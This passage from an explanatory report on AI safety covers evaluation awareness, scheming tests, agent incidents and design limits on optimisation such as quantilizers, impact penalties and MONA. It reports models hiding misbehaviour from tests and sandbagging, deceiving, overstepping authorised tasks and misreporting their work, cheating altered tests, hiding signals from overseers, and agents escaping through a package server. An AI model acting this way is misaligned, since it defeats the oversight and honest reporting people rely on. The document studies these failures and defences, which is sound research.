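Models may also recognise when they're being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic treats this as a growing problem in its 2026 risk report. Some of its models recognised tests and changed their behaviour, and the company thinks this may happen more often than it can detect. Models might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

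Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, they'll measure 0.5%, half the earlier figure, even though the real rate has doubled.

Improvements in a model's behaviour are hard to confirm when the model may recognise that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests may explain part of the fall. The improvement may well be large, but nobody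 can tell from those figures how much of it would carry over to real use.

The research on whether models understand their own situation is less alarming. Uuk and colleagues rated this property "weakly implausible". It was the only one of the eight they assessed that the evidence leaned against, and the study with the best methods was among those with negative results. But this rating depended more than any other on how strictly they scored the studies, and the models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence about current models.

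Models sometimes misbehave even when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, and the newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions after correctly identifying it as a test. Test results can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide it.

More realistic tests would help, but they can hurt people outside the laboratory. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. In one, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade its maintainer. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores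 Can Be Misleading*. That protects outsiders, but a test without the internet is less like real use and may be easier for models to recognise as a test.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report best illustrates how all this affects a safety case. ITmedia, a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sums up METR's response as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't sure the same methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It also suspected,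 from examples Anthropic kept out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the rating itself. If the main reason is limited capability, that reason gets weaker with every release, and the company will need much better evidence about alignment or control to reach the same conclusion about the next model.

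### Deciding to stop

OpenAI staff had twice seen the message board in use before the attack on Hugging Face, so some of the people who could have stopped the agents knew enough to do so. A company with good tests and fast monitors can still fail to act on what its staff have seen.

The strongest evidence that companies do stop is OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness" on difficult tasks, but that a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to overstep.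 OpenAI found the fault before customers did and gave up a product launch because of it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

The decision was probably easier than some future ones will be, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and still had a powerful model to sell without the improvement it gave up. Cancelling a release also doesn't restrict a company's internal use of a model, and the Hugging Face, test-token and Medicare incidents all began with internal use. Outside evaluators have begun to examine internal use too. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use themselves.

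Competition makes stopping harder even for a company that takes the risk seriously. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to other people, and that a delay to fix the problem would cost the company $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so the delay is worth it for society. But if there's a 50% chance that a rival will soon release a model with the same risk, the delay prevents only $50 million of expected harm. And if the company expects to pay for just a fifth of any harm it causes, the delay saves it only $20 million on average, less than the $50 million it costs.

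Full liability would raise the company's saving from $10 million to $50 million. If the rivals also agreed to wait, the saving would rise to $100 million, and the delay would cost less because no rival would get ahead. This is why people with different views of the danger can agree on liability or a joint slowdown.

Anthropic's policies have moved in the direction this reasoning predicts. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that it now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like every company to have to do, and considers the policy a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. Anthropic has also argued that "you can't do safety from second place".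 This argument has some force, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence over the others. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and none will stop if they all act on it.

Pressure inside a company can have the same effect. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that new rules won't fix this unless the culture changes too. This is one person's judgement, but few people were better placed to see how OpenAI weighed test results against launch dates.

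OpenAI's public position is now fairly close to that of its critics. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* quotes the company as saying that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would break antitrust law. If so, agreeing to wait for one another could be illegal, and each company would have to decide whether to stop alone.

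## Can optimisation be limited by design?

Companies would face fewer hard decisions about stopping an agent if the agent itself stopped short of extremes. Developers can try to achieve this by changing how the agent chooses actions and learns, penalising it for side effects, and limiting its money and access. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but the conditions for those guarantees are hard to meet, and most of the methods make the agent less useful.

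### Satisficing

Satisficing means accepting any outcome that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. An agent that has to make at least 100 paperclips succeeds with 100, so it doesn't need to turn the planet into paperclips. But a billion paperclips also meet the threshold, and nothing in the goal discourages the agent from making that many. It may even prefer to make spares and keep recounting, because both make it more certain that it has reached 100. The balance tasks also showed that a language model can overshoot a target even when doing so lowers its score.

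A satisficer is safer if it picks at random from the ordinary actions that pass. But if only one ordinary action in 100 passes, a dangerous action that passes becomes 100 times as likely as it would be if the satisficer picked from all ordinary actions. If one in a million passes, it becomes a million times as likely. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorems about candidates above a threshold could describe this kind of satisficer, so heavy-tailed errors could eliminate its gains too.

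### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed fixing the fraction of actions that pass rather than the score threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces this design, the quantilizer, which Taylor presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted source of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected proxy score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the base might take.

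The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions outside the slice get Q(a) = 0. Inside it, the base probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

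Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's. If the base causes a disaster once in a million times and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 times. This holds however highly the proxy scores the disastrous actions, and nobody has to know which actions those are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if you can't vouch for any particular apple.

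The untrained boat started circling in the lagoon in one run out of 1,000. A 1% quantilizer would pick a circling run at most 10% of the time, whereas selecting the best of 5,000 runs would yield a circling run more than 99% of the time.

How narrow the slice should be depends on how common the flaws are. In the earlier worked example, one candidate in 1,000 had a flaw that added 100 to its score and took 5 units off its true value, V. A quantilizer choosing from the same candidates would do as follows:

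| Slice | Share of the slice with the flaw | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Top 3% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

Selecting the best of 10,000 candidates gave −3.9. The quantilizer avoids such a result as long as the slice it samples from is much larger than the flaw's share of the base distribution, and drawing more candidates doesn't make its results worse. But a developer who doesn't know about the flaw can't tell whether a 1% slice is safe while a 0.1% slice is disastrous.

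### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of a base model's runs is guaranteed to cause at most ten times the base's expected harm, so the guarantee is worthless if the base is unsafe. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's test runs, which would put the limit on cheating at 141%, and a limit above 100% rules nothing out. A less heavily trained base would help. DeepSeek's V3 used exploits in 0.6% of Thaman's cases, which would put the limit at 6%. Human demonstrations may be an even safer base, but they can't cover tasks that no person can do.

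Picking at random does not by itself make an agent safe either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses. In the earlier example with two doors and four outcomes, a maximiser with random rewards avoided shutdown three times in four. A quantilizer whose base distribution gives all four outcomes equal weight also avoids shutdown three times in four. It would accept shutdown more often only if the base distribution gave shutdown more weight.

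The derivation also assumed that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of the base's actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. The base looks harmless on average, but the top slice could consist entirely of harmful actions. Carey proves that if the hidden benefits and harms can both be of any size, only pure imitation still has a guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits aren't, imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

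Risk can also build up over many steps. Suppose a disaster takes three steps and the base takes each with a probability of 1%, so it causes the disaster one time in a million. A 1% quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step could take all three with certainty if each scores well. If it chooses once among complete plans, the chance stays at or below one in 10,000. However, choosing once improves a long plan only slightly. For a plan with 100 decisions that the base gets right half the time, the quantilizer would get about 63 right instead of 50.

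Even if a quantilizer's decisions are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for the base distribution. This suggests using quantilizers only for a small number of important choices, with people checking the results in between.

A limited agent might also hand its work to an unlimited one. Building a maximiser is a very effective way to pass a threshold, so a satisficer has no reason to avoid it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such actions are rare in its base distribution. Companies now train agents to work with other agents, as OpenAI did with its internal research model, so handing over work is no longer unusual and MIRI's reply is weaker. Any agent that the quantilizer can call would need similar limits.

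### Tests of softer selection

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so an ordinary RL agent parked on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers beat the RL agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the mathematical version.

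Nobody seems to have published a test of a quantilizer controlling a current language-model agent. One of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI said in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter that how to train such an AI is an open problem.

The closest recent evidence concerns soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of hedging reduced reward hacking in language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of its tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by about eight or nine percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no setting was best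 for both safety and task success under every type of error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

Soft selection usually gives each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with its score. A candidate whose score is 100 points too high because of an error would therefore still be selected almost every time. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so once a candidate is in the top slice, the size of the error doesn't affect its chance of being selected.

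### Penalties for side effects

Developers can instead let the agent maximise but charge it for changing too much. The usual charge, for drift from a base model, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different charge in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one, and pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

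reward − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / scale

Here Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a, Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(nothing) values. The penalty counts gains as much as losses, so it applies when the agent becomes more powerful as well as when it breaks things.

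Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Taking over a server would raise each to 30. The penalty is the total change divided by the original total, or 60/30 = 2. If the takeover is the only way to earn a reward of 1, an agent with λ = 1 scores 1 − 2 = −1 for it and does nothing. An agent with λ = 0.1 scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and takes over the server. The agent's choice therefore depends on λ, and the original method has no principled way to set it. The method also requires working out the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, which is infeasible for an agent with access to the internet.

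In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) try to solve both problems by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models that review each action, and by adjusting λ after every decision. If the developer will accept harm in 5% of decisions, each harmful decision raises λ by 0.95 of a step and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05 of a step. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel out one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at 5% or less. The guarantee holds even against an adversary, provided that the safe default is always harmless and somebody notices the harm when it happens.

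This is one of the few such methods tested on 2026 agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch took 9 to 12 turns, but in half the cases the experimenters secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in it. The quickest patch took one to four turns and served as the safe default. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each patch.

| Method | Flawed patch accepted | Problem solved |
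|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method hits its targets well but loses most of the benefit of the longer budget. It also does little better than choosing between the patches at random. Randomly taking the thorough patch in one case out of 11, and the quick one otherwise, would let through the same 5% of flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of the problems. The guarantee seems to come mainly from falling back on the safe option, and only slightly from the reviewers.

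Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes. The controller keeps loosening the penalty until something goes wrong, which is acceptable for software flaws but not for a disaster that can happen only once.

### Stopping training early

If optimising harder eventually lowers the true score, developers can try to stop before that point. They often can't measure the true score, so they can't just wait for it to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose a stopping point using only the proxy and a limit on how wrong it can be.

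"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" treats each reward as a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and measures the error in the proxy reward used for training as the angle θ between its direction and that of the true reward. At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches limits on what the agent can do, it has to turn, and each further change in behaviour earns less proxy reward. Once it has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, the true reward may be falling. The paper therefore proposes stopping when the proxy reward gained per unit of change drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain has halved.

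In about 30,000 small simulations, the true reward rose and then fell during ordinary training 19.3% of the time. Early stopping prevented this in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the method stops training as soon as any reward within the assumed angle of the proxy might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

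The guarantee also depends on getting θ right. If the proxy is worse than the developers believe, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They could estimate θ by comparing the proxy with expert judgement on a sample of behaviour, but a sample might easily miss a rare exploit.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary RL rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit several steps ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which removes that incentive by rewarding each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. A step that makes later cheating easier gets no credit for the reward the cheating earns. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

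They tested this in three settings:

- A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA it didn't, and its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
- A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the basis of its own summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
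- A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary RL, it blocked the camera and pushed in two.

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. It also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval. The approval must also be based on a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model later made, the hidden signals came back.

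In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the camera task and replaced perfect approval with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a company could use. In the released data, which relied on perfect approval for MONA, agents trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time and those trained with MONA never did. The best version with a trained model also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The training was also hundreds of times shorter than in the original. The absence of cheating is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that has barely learned the task hasn't had much chance to learn to cheat at it either.

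The MONA paper doesn't recommend using MONA on current systems, because the method rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand as well as bad ones. The paper recommends more monitoring for now, and expects MONA to become necessary when agents can hide their exploits from monitors.

### Limits from outside

Spending limits, step limits and narrow permissions work whatever the agent is trying to do. If the accounting agent's 15,000 calls all cost about the same, a limit of 500 calls would have reduced its $50,000 bill to about $1,700. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggested that the set-up around a model can also prevent most break-ins.

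Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured several of these limits. They told agents to follow the written specifications for real programming jobs, but altered the tests so that a program could pass only by violating its specification, which made any pass a cheat. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary jobs. Letting agents read the tests without changing them preserved performance but blocked only some ways of cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on ordinary jobs from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

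Letting agents stop and flag the job for a person was the most effective change for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary jobs. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. *Instrumental Choices* found a similar result, and together these findings are good evidence that many agents cheat partly because they have no approved way to fail.

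Rewarding the report during training might have a stronger effect, but the reward would be hard to set. Suppose passing a task earns 1, getting caught cheating earns 0, and reporting that the task is impossible earns r. If monitors catch a fraction d of cheating, reporting earns more on average than cheating only if r is above 1 − d. But an honest agent will also give up on any task where its chance of success is below r. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 42 to 65% of cheating on the more complex jobs, so r would have to be above 0.35 with the best monitor and above 0.58 with the weakest. The agent would then abandon many difficult but possible tasks. Rewarding only correct reports would solve this, but developers don't always know which tasks are impossible, as when OpenAI made its spreadsheet task impossible by accident.

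Outside limits also depend on people foreseeing what to forbid. Farquhar and colleagues think that restricting agents to low-risk actions works best where people know which actions are dangerous and there are only a few ways to reach any result. Neither is true of an agent with a general-purpose computer. OpenAI's agents got out through a package server they had permission to use. They also worked together. Limiting each agent doesn't limit what a group can do, so companies also need to limit the group's total spending and access.

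### The price of a limited agent

The most practical objection to all these designs is that a company with a limited agent may lose to a rival with an unlimited one. Few customers would choose an agent that solves 14% of their problems over one that solves 29%. OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-6.1 Astra less "lazy" suggests that there is commercial pressure against limiting agents.

Some of the lost performance isn't worth having, though. In the programming test, Farquhar and colleagues' agent scored lower than the ordinary one on the training reward but wrote better programs. A buyer who looked only at the score, without checking the programs, would choose the worse agent.

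Safeguards also vary a great deal in how much they reduce helpfulness. Wan and colleagues compared their method, in which GPT-4 wrote its own safety rules, with an older defence against harmful outputs. Both reduced unsafe behaviour to about 7%, but GPT-4's helpfulness score fell from 7.6 to 7.3 with their method and to 4.2 with the older defence. GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

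Better proxies would reduce the performance lost to limits, because an agent can safely optimise an accurate proxy harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that developers need both better proxies and limits, since limiting optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and even a fixed one can fail if an agent optimises it too hard. A company that can't limit all its agents could start with those that can spend money, delete data or access other people's systems.
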